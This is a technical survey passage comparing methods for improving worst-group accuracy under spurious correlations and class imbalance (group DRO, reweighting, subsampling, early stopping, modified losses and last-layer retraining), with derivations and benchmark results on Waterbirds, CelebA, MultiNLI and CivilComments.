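Zhai and colleagues say their result justifies Sagawa and colleagues' observation that strong penalties give good worst-group accuracy but significantly lower training accuracy. On Waterbirds the drop was small, with group DRO's average training accuracy falling from 100% to 99.1%. The theorems concern the loss, which can stay well above zero even when the model classifies almost every example correctly. Each group's training loss is therefore a better check than average accuracy of whether a penalty is strong enough.

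The penalty in the theorems pulls parameters toward their starting values, while ordinary weight decay pulls them toward zero. In the two-point example, unpenalized training from $(1,0,0)$ ends at $(\frac13,\frac23,-\frac43)$. A tiny penalty on the distance from the start gives nearly the same result, but tiny weight decay, given enough time, leads to about $(0,1,-1)$. Neither result depends noticeably on the weights assigned to the two points. But in a pretrained network, strong weight decay could erase useful features that a penalty on the distance from the start would protect.

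A recent language-model experiment is consistent with the general direction of the theory. *STaR-DRO* uses its variant of group DRO to train Llama-3.2-3B to label passages in messages between patients and clinicians. Raising weight decay from 0.01 to 0.1 lowered the validation loss in all nine groups, by between 0.016 and 0.068. The range of group losses went from about 0.22–0.34 to 0.21–0.29. The paper reports that this roughly halved the spread, but by these figures the spread shrank by about a third. The comparison covers only two penalty strengths on one model.

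### Learning speeds and early stopping

Early stopping relies on the weights having an effect before the model fits everything. To explain this effect, Zhao and Thrampoulidis replaced the network with a bilinear model, in which the class scores of example $i$ are

$$W h_i .$$

The matrix $W$ is the final classifier, and the vector $h_i$ stands for the features a network would compute from the example. Gradient descent adjusts both freely. The loss is the squared distance between the scores and a target, the usual one-hot label shifted so that its entries sum to zero.

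Suppose there are two common and two rare classes, with $R$ examples in each common class for every example in a rare one. The model has to learn three distinctions: between the common classes, between common and rare classes, and between the rare classes. The strength $\sigma$ of each distinction is a singular value of the matrix whose columns are the targets. Repeating a column $R$ times multiplies the length of the corresponding pattern by $\sqrt R$. With one example per rare class, the strengths are therefore $\sqrt R$, $\sqrt{(R+1)/2}$ and 1, in that order.

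The strength sets the speed of learning. For one distinction, let $u$ be the size of its component in the classifier and, equally, in the features. Gradient descent with very small steps gives

$$\frac{du}{dt}=(\sigma-u^2)\,u .$$

While $u$ is tiny, this is close to $\sigma u$, so $u$ grows exponentially at rate $\sigma$. Starting from $e^{-\delta}$, $u$ takes about $\delta/\sigma$ time to reach a noticeable size, then quickly levels off at $\sqrt\sigma$. ERM therefore learns to tell the common classes apart $\sqrt R$ times sooner than the rare ones.

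Zhao and Thrampoulidis then weighted each example by the inverse square root of its class's frequency. This multiplies each distinction's growth rate by a factor that is larger for the rare classes. These are the learning times for $R=10$, in units of the time ERM takes to learn the rare classes.

| Distinction | ERM | Reweighting |
|---|---|---|
| Between the common classes | 0.32 | 0.30 |
| Between common and rare classes | 0.43 | 0.34 |
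| Between the rare classes | 1.00 | 0.30 |

Only the ratios within a column matter, because multiplying all weights by a constant changes every time in the column by the same factor. Under ERM, the last distinction takes 3.2 times as long to learn as the first for $R=10$ and 10 times as long for $R=100$. With reweighting, the ratio never exceeds $\sqrt2$, however uneven the classes are.

Both methods end at the same scores because the model is large enough to match every target exactly.

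In their MNIST experiment, where $R$ was also 10, ERM learned the three distinctions in the predicted order, at steps 40, 150 and 183, and reweighting evened out the pace. The spacing did not match the model's predicted times, which are 40, 54 and 126 when scaled so that the first is 40. Accuracy on new images showed a similar pattern, with ERM improving on the rare digits only after about 100 steps.

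The experiment used weights proportional to the inverse frequency, not its square root. Such weights would overcorrect in the bilinear model, which would learn the rare distinction $\sqrt R$ times sooner than the common one. When 0 and 1 were rare and 2 and 3 were common, the reweighted network classified the rare digits correctly from the start. Zhao and Thrampoulidis attribute this result to easy digits, but overcorrection may have contributed.

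These results concern imbalanced classes, not spurious attributes. The bilinear model has no inputs, so it cannot represent a background that correlates with a label or make predictions for new examples. It explains why weights speed up the fitting of rare examples, but not why stopping training early should lead a network to recognize waterbirds on land by the bird rather than the background.

### Early stopping compared with a penalty

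Stopping early resembles adding a penalty because parameters that start near zero have little time to grow. For a linear model with squared loss, $t$ steps at learning rate $\eta$ act roughly like a penalty of $1/(\eta t)$. In the two-point example with weights of 0.9 and 0.1, ten steps at a rate of 0.5 give predictions of 0.96 and −0.30, while the matching penalty of 0.2 gives 0.86 and −0.18. The model misclassifies the example with weight 0.1 during the first five steps, as it does under a strong penalty.

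Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression*, proved that the resemblance between early stopping and an L2 penalty extends to all smooth convex losses. When the stopping time and penalty strength are matched, the two sets of parameters differ in length by a factor between 0.585 and 3.415 and in direction by at most 45 degrees. This guarantee is loose, because two linear classifiers 45 degrees apart can disagree on a quarter of all inputs.

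They also showed that, for a broad class of problems where labels are noisy and the model can fit all of them, the number of examples needed for a nearly optimal error rate grows only polynomially with early stopping. It grows exponentially for any classifier that fits all its training data, including one trained to convergence. These results concern average error rather than error on individual groups. The stopping time in the proof also depends on the true parameters, which are unknown in practice, so the theorem describes what early stopping can achieve when the stopping time is chosen perfectly.

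### Noise and removable neurons

Other methods limit memorization more directly. Differential privacy is a formal limit on how much any one training example can change the outcome of training. The standard algorithm enforces it by capping each example's gradient and adding random noise. Kulynych, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *What You See is What You Get*, proved that such training also limits the difference between a model's behavior on training data and on new data. For any measure of behavior between 0 and 1, the expected difference is at most about

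$$\frac{e^{\kappa}-1}{e^{\kappa}+1},$$

where a smaller $\kappa$ means stricter privacy. They derived a related guarantee for the accuracy of small groups.

The bound is 5 percentage points for $\kappa=0.1$ but 76 for $\kappa=2$. The comparison of private methods on CelebA used values of $\kappa$ from 2 to 12, where the theorem guarantees little. In practice, however, the gap between training and test accuracy on the worst group shrank as privacy became stricter.

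When privacy was not required, Kulynych and colleagues kept the noise, dropped the cap, and compared this method with an L2 penalty, choosing the stopping epoch on validation data in both cases. Under group DRO, noise gave higher worst-group accuracy on three of five datasets, including MultiNLI (78.0% against 75.9%). It was slightly worse on CelebA and much worse on iNaturalist, a dataset of species photographs (56.4% against 67.3%). Noise is therefore a reasonable alternative to a penalty, but it needs equally careful tuning.

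Nanfack and Belilovsky (2025), in *FairDropout*, let the network memorize but confine the memorization to removable neurons. During training, each example uses a shared set of neurons and its own random subset of the rest. At test time, only the shared neurons stay active. They tried this because of what they found in a ResNet50 trained by ERM on CelebA. They had to remove fewer neurons to change its prediction for a blond man than for someone in another group, and removing those neurons raised worst-group test accuracy in about 75% of cases.

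On CelebA, a network trained this way had a worst-group accuracy of about 45% with all its neurons and about 80% with only the shared ones. The advantage was smaller in a benchmark where every method was tuned on worst-class accuracy, without group labels. There, FairDropout reached 75.6% on CelebA, against 69.1% for ERM, and 77.8% on Waterbirds, against 57.6%. The gain on MultiNLI, from 66.4% to 70.3%, is not much larger than the variation between runs. Comparing against the untuned network's 45% therefore overstates how much of the problem only this method can solve.

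### Lower accuracy elsewhere and the need for group labels

Leaving training data unfitted can lower average accuracy. The drop was up to 2.8 points when Sagawa and colleagues used group DRO with early stopping, and it has been larger in other settings. In Kulynych and colleagues' private training runs on CelebA, sampling small groups more often lowered average accuracy by about 8 points, but it also reduced the largest gap between groups by 40 to 60 points. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* reports that, on one version of the artificial Squares dataset, group DRO raised accuracy on minority examples from almost zero to about half but lowered both confidence and accuracy on the majority.

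Choosing when to stop is hard because the epoch with the best average performance can be the worst one for a small group. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021), a thesis on distribution shift, compares stopping rules on BiasedSST, a sentiment dataset with a planted shortcut. Choosing the model with the lowest average validation error gave an accuracy of 0 on the worst group. A rule that judged models under adversarially chosen shifts, and needed no group labels, achieved about 60% of the worst-group accuracy possible with known groups.

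Methods that infer the groups during training have this problem too. *Just Train Twice* (2021) describes one that trains a first model for a limited number of epochs, gives more weight to the examples it got wrong, and trains again. Its worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and CelebA fell sharply when the settings, including the number of epochs, were chosen by average rather than worst-group validation accuracy. The same happened with two other methods that use no group labels in training. *ProME* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) still uses validation data with group labels to choose among the saved versions of its network.

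Kumar (2026), in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, avoids choosing an epoch by waiting until the network has fitted its data. Kumar then blurs each training image and records whether the predicted class changes. On Waterbirds, it changed for 70% of the birds on the wrong background but only 6% of the others. Retraining with more weight on the images whose predicted class changed raised worst-group accuracy from 57.3% to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% when the true groups were known. Kumar takes the fragile predictions as a sign of memorization, but blurring may erase the bird and leave the background, which would also change the predictions for birds on the wrong background. The test covers one dataset, one random seed and one blur size.

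### Early stopping in real applications

Zhai and colleagues doubt that early stopping is a general remedy. They grant that it helps on some easy tasks, but argue that even with it, reweighting and group DRO do not significantly improve on ERM in real applications. One of their two sources is *WILDS* (2020), a benchmark built from practical problems such as tumor detection and wildlife monitoring. *WILDS* supports their claim because it used a form of early stopping for every method, choosing the best epoch on validation data.

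The WILDS results are weaker evidence about regularization in general than about early stopping. WILDS mostly tuned settings such as the learning rate for ERM and reused them for group DRO, with a fixed step size for the group weights. It therefore tested group DRO with early stopping but did not search for the much stronger penalty that group DRO may need.

Group DRO guards only against changes in the proportions of known groups. Many WILDS tasks instead test models on hospitals, regions or camera locations that are missing from the training data. Early stopping can keep a network from memorizing 56 waterbirds, but it cannot supply information about a new hospital.

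## Changed losses and retrained last layers

Strong penalties and early stopping keep group weights effective by leaving some training data unfitted. The proofs about fitted models do not rule out other remedies, because the final solution still depends on the shape of the loss and on which examples are in the training set. Zhai and colleagues suggest changing the loss so that either the weights keep their effect or small groups get larger margins. Another remedy keeps the usual loss but retrains the network's last layer on balanced data.

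### Losses with polynomial tails

Under the logistic loss, giving an example a weight of $w$ has the same effect as subtracting $\log w$ from its score, which hardly matters once scores are large. Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2022), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, blame this on the exponential tail of the loss rather than on overparameterization. Suppose that the loss instead falls as $1/z^\alpha$ for large scores $z$. Then

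$$\frac{w}{z^\alpha}=\frac{1}{(z/w^{1/\alpha})^\alpha},$$

so the weight divides the score by a constant factor, which matters as much at a score of 5,000 as at a score of 5.

Their polynomially tailed loss is

$$\ell_{\alpha,\beta}(z)=\begin{cases}\ell_{\text{left}}(z) & \text{if } z<\beta,\\[2pt] \dfrac{1}{[z-(\beta-1)]^{\alpha}} & \text{if } z\ge\beta.\end{cases}$$

For scores below $\beta$, the loss can take any form that keeps the whole function convex, decreasing and differentiable. Wang and colleagues used $\beta=1$ and a rescaled logistic loss in their experiments.

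They proved that when a linear classifier can separate the data and the steps are small, gradient descent converges to the direction

$$\hat\theta_\alpha=\arg\min_{\|\theta\|_2=1}\ \sum_{i=1}^n\frac{w_i}{(y_i\langle\theta,x_i\rangle)^\alpha}\quad\text{subject to}\quad y_i\langle\theta,x_i\rangle>0\ \text{ for all } i .$$

This formula depends on the weights but not on the starting point, $\beta$ or $\ell_{\text{left}}$. Once all scores are large, doubling the parameters divides every example's loss by about $2^\alpha$. The examples' relative importance therefore stays the same as the parameters grow, whereas under the logistic loss the examples nearest the boundary increasingly dominate the loss.

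In the earlier two-point example, weights of 0.9 and 0.1 with $\alpha=1$ give the direction $(0.20, 0.79, -0.58)$, in which the first example's score is about 2.6 times the second's. Equal weights give $(0, 0.71, -0.71)$, the max-margin direction that logistic training approaches whatever the weights.

A ninefold weight raises the score much less than ninefold. For perpendicular examples of equal length and $\alpha=1$, the scores are proportional to the cube root of the weights, so the weight ratio of 62 in Waterbirds would give a score ratio of only about 4. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend weights more extreme than the inverse of a group's share. Each example contributes to the parameters in proportion to its score. If one class has $\tau$ times as many examples as the other, the rare class matches the common one only if its scores are $\tau$ times as high, which requires weights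 $\tau^3$ times as large.

Their theorem confirms this for two clusters with perpendicular centers and far more dimensions than examples. If the weight is between $\tau^3/2$ and $2\tau^3$, the error on balanced test data can go to zero in cases where the max-margin classifier's error stays at 1/8 or more. The theorem covers imbalanced classes without a spurious attribute.

Wang and colleagues also trained a ResNet50 on 2% of CelebA, with groups of 1,446, 1,308, 468 and 33 images. They used no regularization and, except in the early-stopping runs, kept training past 100% training accuracy. The table gives the average accuracy (%) over ten random seeds on a test set with 180 images from each group.

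| Training | Logistic-type loss | Polynomially tailed loss |
|---|---|---|
| No weights | 79.6 | 78.5 |
| Inverse-frequency weights | 79.3 | 80.7 |
| Squared weights | 78.7 | 82.7 |
| Inverse-frequency weights, early stopping | 84.9 | 84.0 |
| Squared weights, early stopping | 85.1 | 85.9 |

Without early stopping, the weights helped only under the polynomially tailed loss. But early stopping with the usual loss did better than training to convergence with either loss, so changing the tail is most useful when the goal is for the network to fit all its data.

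Worst-group accuracy in the fitted networks was 43.1% with the usual loss and 53.3% with the polynomially tailed loss, using a tuned $\alpha$ and tuned weights. Group DRO reached 60.4% with the usual loss and 66.5% with the polynomially tailed loss. Group DRO therefore still outperformed ERM here, although Sagawa and colleagues had found no such advantage on the full dataset. Subsampling reached 72.1%, though with a standard error of 8.6 points.

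Zhai and colleagues' theorems extend the linear result to weights that change during training, provided the weights settle at positive values. No theorem covers deep networks. The method also needs a group label for every training example, and further labels for tuning.

### The vector-scaling loss

Kini, Oymak and colleagues (2021), in *Label-Imbalanced and Group-Sensitive Classification under Overparameterization*, change the margins directly. For an example in group $g$ with score $z=y f(x)$, where $f(x)$ is the model's output, their vector-scaling loss is

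$$\ell_{\text{VS}}=\omega_g\,\log\!\big(1+e^{\iota_g}e^{-\Delta_g z}\big).$$

Each group has a weight $\omega_g$, an additive term $\iota_g$ and a multiplicative factor $\Delta_g$. For large scores, the loss is approximately

$$\omega_g\,e^{\iota_g}e^{-\Delta_g z}=\exp\!\big(-(\Delta_g z-\iota_g-\log\omega_g)\big).$$

The additive term only shifts the score, as the weight does, so the effect of both fades. The factor $\Delta_g$ scales the score, so its effect remains. Eventually the examples with the smallest $\Delta_g z$ dominate the loss, and a linear classifier approaches the direction of

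$$\arg\min_\theta\|\theta\|_2^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad y_i\langle\theta,x_i\rangle\ \ge\ \frac{1}{\Delta_{g}}\ \text{ for every example } i \text{ in group } g .$$

When every $\Delta_g$ equals 1, this is the ordinary max-margin classifier. A smaller $\Delta_g$ gives a group a larger margin. If $\Delta_g$ is 0.5 for the first example in the two-point dataset and 1 for the second, the solution is $(\frac13,\frac53,-\frac43)$, which gives them scores of 2 and 1 regardless of their weights and additive terms.

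Kini and colleagues proved the result for linear models on linearly separable data. Their main theorem compares two classes, and they extended it to two groups.

The factors have the opposite effect at the start of training. The strength of an example's pull on a linear model is proportional to

$$\omega_g\,\Delta_g\,\frac{1}{1+e^{\Delta_g z-\iota_g}} .$$

When all scores are zero, $\Delta_g$ acts like a weight, so a small $\Delta_g$ makes a group count for less. On Waterbirds, Kini and colleagues set $\Delta_g$ to $(n_g/n_{\max})^{0.3}$, where $n_{\max}$ is the size of the largest group, which gives 0.29 for waterbirds on land. In the limit, this group's required margin is 3.5 times that of landbirds on land, but at first each of its images has only 0.29 times the weight, ignoring any additive terms. A larger $\iota_g$ compensates by increasing the last fraction in the formula.

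They tested these roles on a version of CIFAR-10 in which the most common class had 100 times as many images as the rarest. After 200 epochs, a network trained with multiplicative factors alone had fitted about 93% of the training data, compared with 97% for one that also used additive terms. After 300 epochs, the two networks had almost the same accuracy on balanced test data. This agrees with the theory that additive terms speed up training but do not determine the solution it reaches.

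### Additive margins in theory and practice

Earlier losses for imbalanced classes used additive terms. In 2019, Kaidi Cao and colleagues proposed the label-distribution-aware margin loss, which subtracts a margin from the score of the correct class. *Long-tailed Visual Recognition via Gaussian Clouded Logit Adjustment* (2023) recounts that they derived a margin inversely proportional to the fourth root of the class's frequency, so a class 100 times rarer than another gets a margin about 3.2 times as large.

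Menon, Jayasumana and colleagues used the logarithm of the class frequency instead, in *Long-tail learning via logit adjustment* (2021). *Long-Tailed Partial Label Learning via Dynamic Rebalancing* (2023) explains this choice with Bayes' rule. The probability of class $y$ given an input $x$ is proportional to $P(x\mid y)\,P_{\text{train}}(y)$, so a well-trained model's score for that class includes $\log P_{\text{train}}(y)$. Subtracting this term after training gives scores suited to equally common classes. The loss version adds the term to the scores during training, so the model learns scores without it.

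With unlimited data, this loss minimizes the balanced error, the average of the classes' error rates. But *An Analytical Model for Overparameterized Learning Under Class Imbalance* (2025) proves that when a finite training set is linearly separable, gradient descent on the logit-adjusted loss converges to the same direction as the ordinary max-margin classifier. Adding a constant to each class's score is equivalent to starting the classifier with different bias terms, which do not affect the final direction. The added constants therefore do not produce a larger margin in the limit.

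Kini and colleagues' results on Waterbirds fit this theory. After 300 epochs, worst-group accuracy was 68.1% with the usual loss, 70.1% with additive terms, 75.4% with multiplicative factors and 76.7% with both. Group DRO reached 75.2% on its own and 79.9% with multiplicative factors. The standard deviations were about 2 points, so the additive terms had no clear effect.

Other experiments contradict the simple ranking. On the imbalanced CIFAR-10 data, additive terms alone gave a balanced accuracy of 80.8%, compared with 79.6% for multiplicative factors alone. When five of the ten classes were equally rare, the figures were 78.2% and 73.3%. Kini and colleagues tuned these settings on the test images, which makes small differences hard to interpret. But Wang and colleagues also found that additive terms did better than multiplicative factors, on cats and dogs with a 10:1 imbalance. They trained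 their networks until they fitted the data and tuned the settings on separate validation images. Balanced accuracy was 60.5% for the usual loss, 60.2% with multiplicative factors, 66.9% with additive terms and 69.3% with both. Their polynomially tailed loss reached 67.3%.

This is likely because these runs ended long before the limit. The best additive setting for cats and dogs was three times the logarithm of the class frequency, which shifts the boundary between the classes by $3\log 10$, or about 6.9. This shift, like the smaller one from reweighting Waterbirds, can still matter at the end of an ordinary run. The theorem identifies which terms eventually vanish, but it doesn't show which ones help most after a few hundred epochs.

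Results also depend heavily on tuning. When Wang and colleagues first searched only the range that Kini and colleagues had published, the vector-scaling loss reached 58.6%, less than the usual loss achieved. Wang and colleagues also object that the work on multiplicative factors gives little practical guidance on choosing them. For two Gaussian clusters, Kini and colleagues do derive the best ratio of margins, which makes the two classes' error rates equal. *Importance Tempering* (2022) chooses margins to reduce worst-group error rather than the average error that earlier work had considered.

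Like the polynomially tailed loss, the group version of the vector-scaling loss requires a group label for every training example. The gap in max-margin theory that Zhao and Thrampoulidis describe also applies to it when it is used with deep networks. The highest figure that Kini and colleagues report on Waterbirds is 79.9%, below the 86.0% that group DRO reached with early stopping in the earlier experiments.

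### Retraining the last layer on balanced data

Menon, Rawat and Kumar had already shown that a fitted network can contain good features but combine them badly in its last layer. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022), Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson tested the features more directly by removing the background. A ResNet50 they trained with ERM on Waterbirds-style images had a worst-group accuracy of 73.8% on ordinary test images and 93.7% when the same birds appeared on plain gray. Even a network trained without any birds on the wrong background went from 38.4% to 94%. The networks had learned to recognize birds, but the background could outweigh the bird features in their predictions.

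Their method, deep feature reweighting, replaces only the last layer:

1. Train the whole network with ERM on the training data, without group labels.
2. Discard the last layer, and use the rest of the network to compute features for held-out images whose groups are known. A ResNet50 gives 2,048 numbers per image.
3. Keep all the held-out images from the smallest group and a random sample of the same size from each other group.
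4. Fit a logistic regression to these features with an L1 penalty, which grows with the absolute size of the weights and sets many of them to zero.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 ten times with different samples, and average the resulting weights.

Kirichenko and colleagues used the validation set as the held-out data. They used one half to choose the strength of the penalty, then fitted the last layer on the whole set. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent for this method, two variants that retrain on training data, ERM, and group DRO. The group DRO results come from earlier work.

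| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 74.9 | 46.9 | 65.9 | 55.6 |
| Group DRO | 91.4 | 88.9 | 77.7 | 69.9 |
| Last layer retrained on validation data | 92.9 | 88.3 | 74.7 | 70.1 |
| Last layer retrained on training data | 90.2 | 80.7 | 71.5 | 58.0 |
| The same, with minority groups left out of step 1 | 89.9 | 89.0 | 73.0 | 66.5 |

Retraining on validation data roughly matched group DRO on three datasets and was 3 points lower on MultiNLI. Its average accuracy was 0.7 to 4.9 points lower than ERM's. The method needs group labels only for the validation set, while group DRO also needs them for the training set. Kirichenko and colleagues point out that almost all competing methods already tune on group-labeled validation data, so they see no reason not to train on it too.

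### Why retraining one layer works

The method balances the groups by discarding examples rather than weighting them, so the balance affects the solution even if the new layer fits all of its data.

It also helps that the network has not fitted the held-out examples. Once it has memorized a blond man from the training set, his features may no longer resemble those of a new blond man, so a classifier fitted to them learns the wrong boundary. The last two rows of the table test this with the same training data. In the final row, the network never saw the minority groups while learning its features, so their examples were new when the last layer was fitted. This raised worst-group accuracy from 80.7% to 89.0% on CelebA and from 58.0% to 66.5% on CivilComments, but made no difference on Waterbirds. The advantage of validation data on Waterbirds may be partly due to having more of it, since retraining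 used about 500 validation images, compared with 224 in a balanced sample of the training set.

Another advantage of retraining only the last layer is its small number of parameters. When Kirichenko and colleagues also reset the last residual block and retrained it on the balanced data, worst-group accuracy fell from 93.1% to 90.7% on Waterbirds and from 88.3% to 83.0% on CelebA. Retraining every layer from random parameters gave only 35.6% and 77.8%, but this also discards pretraining. A fairer test of the extra parameters' effect is fine-tuning a whole pretrained network on just the balanced data, which gave 89.3% and 84.4%.

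The retrained last layer can itself be overparameterized. On Waterbirds, it has 2,048 input features and is fit to about 500 examples. Without the L1 penalty, worst-group accuracy dropped from 92.9% to 87.7%. Regularization therefore still matters, but it is easy to tune because fitting one layer takes little time.

### How much of the gain comes from balance

Later work reported that retraining the last layer helped even when the held-out data was not group-balanced, which suggested that retraining itself corrects a network's bias. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (Hill, LaBonte and colleagues, 2025) first investigated whether neural collapse was the cause. Neural collapse is a late stage of training in which the features of all training examples in a class shrink towards their average. Under this hypothesis, larger groups would dominate that average and bias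 the original last layer. The features of held-out examples would not have collapsed, so fitting a new last layer to them might produce a max-margin classifier that treats the groups more equally.

Their measurements did not support this idea. The features had not collapsed even after more than three times the usual training. The new layer was still some way from the max-margin classifier after ten times the usual number of steps, which fits the slow convergence expected in theory. A group's smallest margin also predicted its test accuracy poorly, with correlations between −0.14 and 0.53.

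They then varied the ratio of minority to majority examples from 0.05 to 1 in both stages, keeping the amount of data in each stage constant. Retraining clearly helped only when the held-out data were more balanced than the training data, and hurt when they were less balanced. On Waterbirds and CivilComments, the accuracy of a retrained network correlated strongly (above 0.9) with that of an ERM network trained at the same ratio. On MultiNLI, however, worst-group accuracy fell as the groups approached equal size.

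This also explains methods that seem to need no group labels. Automatic feature reweighting gives more weight to held-out examples when the first network assigns their correct class a low probability. These examples come disproportionately from small groups, so the weights partly balance the groups. Hill and colleagues found that balancing only the classes in the held-out data could match the best class-balanced ERM network, even when the first network had been trained with a poor balancing method. *Thumb on the Scale* studies the best weights for retraining a last layer that cannot fit all its data. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (2026) instead removes the correlations between features before fitting the linear classifier.

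### When the features are missing

The second stage is a linear model, so the theory of logistic regression applies to it. No theorem guarantees that the first stage produces the features the second stage needs. On Waterbirds, these features came largely from pretraining. When the network was trained from random parameters, retraining the last layer reached only 53.9% on Waterbirds but still reached 85.0% on the much larger CelebA.

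A very strong spurious correlation can also limit what the network learns. Kirichenko and colleagues colored handwritten digits so that the color matched the class in a chosen share of the training images. When it matched in 95% of them, retraining the last layer raised worst-group accuracy from 40.8% to 91.6%, close to the 94.5% of a network trained without the correlation. When it always matched, retraining raised accuracy from zero to 77.3%. In a harder test, each image paired a simple digit with a photograph of a car or truck, and the digit always matched the label. The features then held too little information about the vehicle for a new last layer to classify it well.

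Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, applied last-layer retraining to medical data. They found that it can improve worst-group accuracy but that the retrained classifier remains susceptible to spurious correlations. Retraining on balanced data can reduce the last layer's weight on a spurious feature, but it cannot separate that feature from the relevant one if the earlier layers have mixed them together.

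## Subsampling compared with reweighting

Last-layer retraining balances the groups by discarding examples. Researchers can also do this when training a whole network, though it seems wasteful. On CelebA, it means discarding 157,222 of the 162,770 training photographs. Reweighting balances the groups while keeping all the data, and with unlimited data the two methods would produce the same model.

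### Deleting points and weighting them

With $m$ groups and the usual weights, reweighting minimizes

$$\frac1m\sum_{g}\hat L_g(\theta).$$

Subsampling minimizes the same expression as reweighting, except that it computes each $\hat L_g$ from only as many examples as the smallest group has. As the dataset grows, both versions of $\hat L_g$ approach the group's true loss, so the two objectives converge.

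Subsampling and reweighting differ when a model fits a finite training set. Suppose a classifier with one input and a threshold is trained on majority-class points at −4, −3, −2 and −1 and a single minority-class point at 3. The max-margin threshold is 1, halfway between the nearest points of the two classes. Training with logistic loss approaches this threshold whatever positive weights the points are given. Subsampling keeps only one majority point, and the threshold stays at 1 only if that point is −1. If it is −3, for example, the threshold moves to 0. Idrissi and colleagues say that reweighting does not affect the support vectors, while subsampling probably removes some.

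Deleting majority points also changes which feature requires less memorization. In the earlier count, with 900 majority and 100 minority points, a model using the spurious feature had to memorize 100 points, and one using the core feature had to memorize about 160. Subsampling reduces the majority to 100 points. A model using the spurious feature must still memorize the 100 minority points, but one using the core feature misclassifies 15.9% of the remaining 200 points, so it must memorize only about 32.

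The linear model of memorization gives the same result. For the subsampled data, the lowest expected total is about 93 with the core feature alone and 200 with the spurious feature alone. As in the earlier example with equal groups, the best classifier ignores the spurious feature and misclassifies about 16% of new points in each group. The minority error is far lower than before subsampling, but the average error, weighted by the original group proportions, more than doubles.

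### Large networks on a small part of the data

Sagawa and colleagues tested this prediction on CelebA, Waterbirds and their simulated data. With subsampling, larger models had lower worst-group error on all three, the opposite of what happened with reweighting. On CelebA, a large network trained on 3.4% of the data had a worst-group error of 15.1%. The best reweighted network, also the smallest, had an error of 25.6%.

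The subsampled network's average error was 11.1%, about the same as the small reweighted network's but more than twice that of the widest network trained with ERM. Sagawa and colleagues describe a tension between using a large model and using all the data. Both lower average error, but in their experiments a low worst-group error required giving up one of them. Earlier work on imbalanced data had concluded that reweighting was usually at least as good as subsampling.

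### A comparison with equal tuning

Strong regularization or early stopping can make reweighting work in a large network, so a fair comparison with subsampling has to tune both methods. Idrissi and colleagues did this on four datasets, using ResNet50 for images and BERT for text. For each method and dataset, they drew 50 random combinations of settings such as learning rate, batch size and weight decay. They ran each combination five times and chose the settings and stopping epoch by worst-group validation accuracy.

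The table gives worst-group test accuracy in percent. The results in the last column come from runs chosen only among those with a weight decay of 0.0001 and no early stopping.

| Method | CelebA | Waterbirds | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Average | Average with weak regularization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 79.7 | 85.5 | 67.6 | 61.3 | 73.5 | 64.1 |
| Reweighting | 84.3 | 87.6 | 69.6 | 72.0 | 78.4 | 66.4 |
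| Subsampling | 85.6 | 89.1 | 68.9 | 71.8 | 78.8 | 77.3 |
| Group DRO | 86.9 | 87.1 | 78.0 | 69.9 | 80.5 | 70.2 |

With full tuning, the three methods that use group labels had similar averages. Group DRO's small lead came entirely from MultiNLI. On the other three datasets, subsampling averaged 82.2%, and reweighting and group DRO both averaged 81.3%. In a statistical test, the three methods differed significantly only on MultiNLI. Group DRO's advantage over reweighting on the image datasets in 2019 was therefore probably due to chance or to differences in tuning.

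With weak regularization, reweighting lost 12 points and group DRO lost 10.3, but subsampling lost only 1.5. Reweighting was then just 2.3 points better than ERM, as expected for networks that fit all their training data. Accuracy often peaked early and then declined with reweighting and group DRO, but stayed steadier over long runs with subsampling. Idrissi and colleagues saw a similar contrast in a linear simulation with 1,200 noise features, where reweighting worked only if they stopped training at the right time.

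Subsampling also depended less on group labels in the validation data, though no method did well without them. With settings chosen by average validation accuracy instead, subsampling lost 10.4 points, group DRO 14.9 and reweighting 17.2.

Idrissi and colleagues recommend trying subsampling first, partly because it is fast. An epoch took 5 minutes with subsampling, 33 with reweighting and 39 with group DRO. These times exaggerate the advantage when subsampling needs more epochs. On Waterbirds, the best subsampled run processed about 39,000 images (about 175 epochs of 224), more than the roughly 14,000 in the best reweighted run (three epochs of 4,795). On CelebA, subsampling processed far fewer images than reweighting, about 45,000 compared with one million.

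### The MultiNLI exception

On MultiNLI, group DRO was 8.4 points ahead of reweighting and 9.1 ahead of subsampling. Idrissi and colleagues suggest that the spurious correlation is too mild for the benefits of balancing to outweigh its drawbacks. Most pairs contain no negation word, so a model has to learn much else about the sentences to do well. Balancing removes the correlation completely, but subsampling does so by discarding most of the sentences the model could learn from. Reweighting has a similar drawback when training lasts only a few epochs. Group DRO can correct a mild correlation without giving all six groups equal weight.

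The amount of discarded data cannot be the whole explanation, because subsampling keeps 4.4% of MultiNLI but only 3.4% of CelebA, where it works well. The difference probably depends on how much a pretrained network still has to learn from the training set. A few thousand examples may be enough to learn to recognize blond hair, but not to learn how one sentence contradicts another. This is a conjecture, and Idrissi and colleagues support theirs only with the comparison across datasets and one hand-picked sentence pair. Hill and colleagues found that worst-group accuracy on MultiNLI fell as the groups approached equal size, which also suggests that full balance is the wrong target there.

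### Why early-stopped reweighting resembles subsampling

Idrissi and colleagues reweighted by drawing examples from every group equally often, with replacement. Early in training, the network has then seen every example from a small group many times but only some of the examples from a large one. After $k$ draws from a group of $N$ examples, the expected number of different examples is

$$N\left(1-\Big(1-\frac1N\Big)^{k}\right).$$

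If the four CelebA groups are sampled equally and with replacement, one epoch has 162,770 draws, or about 40,700 per group. The network trains on about 44% of the images in each of the two largest groups and on each of the 1,387 images of blond men about 29 times, so stopping after one epoch amounts to training on a subsample.

Reweighting resembles subsampling only briefly. Idrissi and colleagues report that their best reweighted network stopped after three epochs, having seen 44% of the large groups. Three epochs would cover about 83% if each epoch had as many draws as there are training images. Even 44% is far more than the 2% that subsampling keeps, so early stopping must also help in other ways, such as by ending training before the network memorizes the small groups. Zhao and Thrampoulidis likewise found an early benefit in a model that uses every example at every step, so unseen data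 cannot explain that benefit.

### Distribution tails

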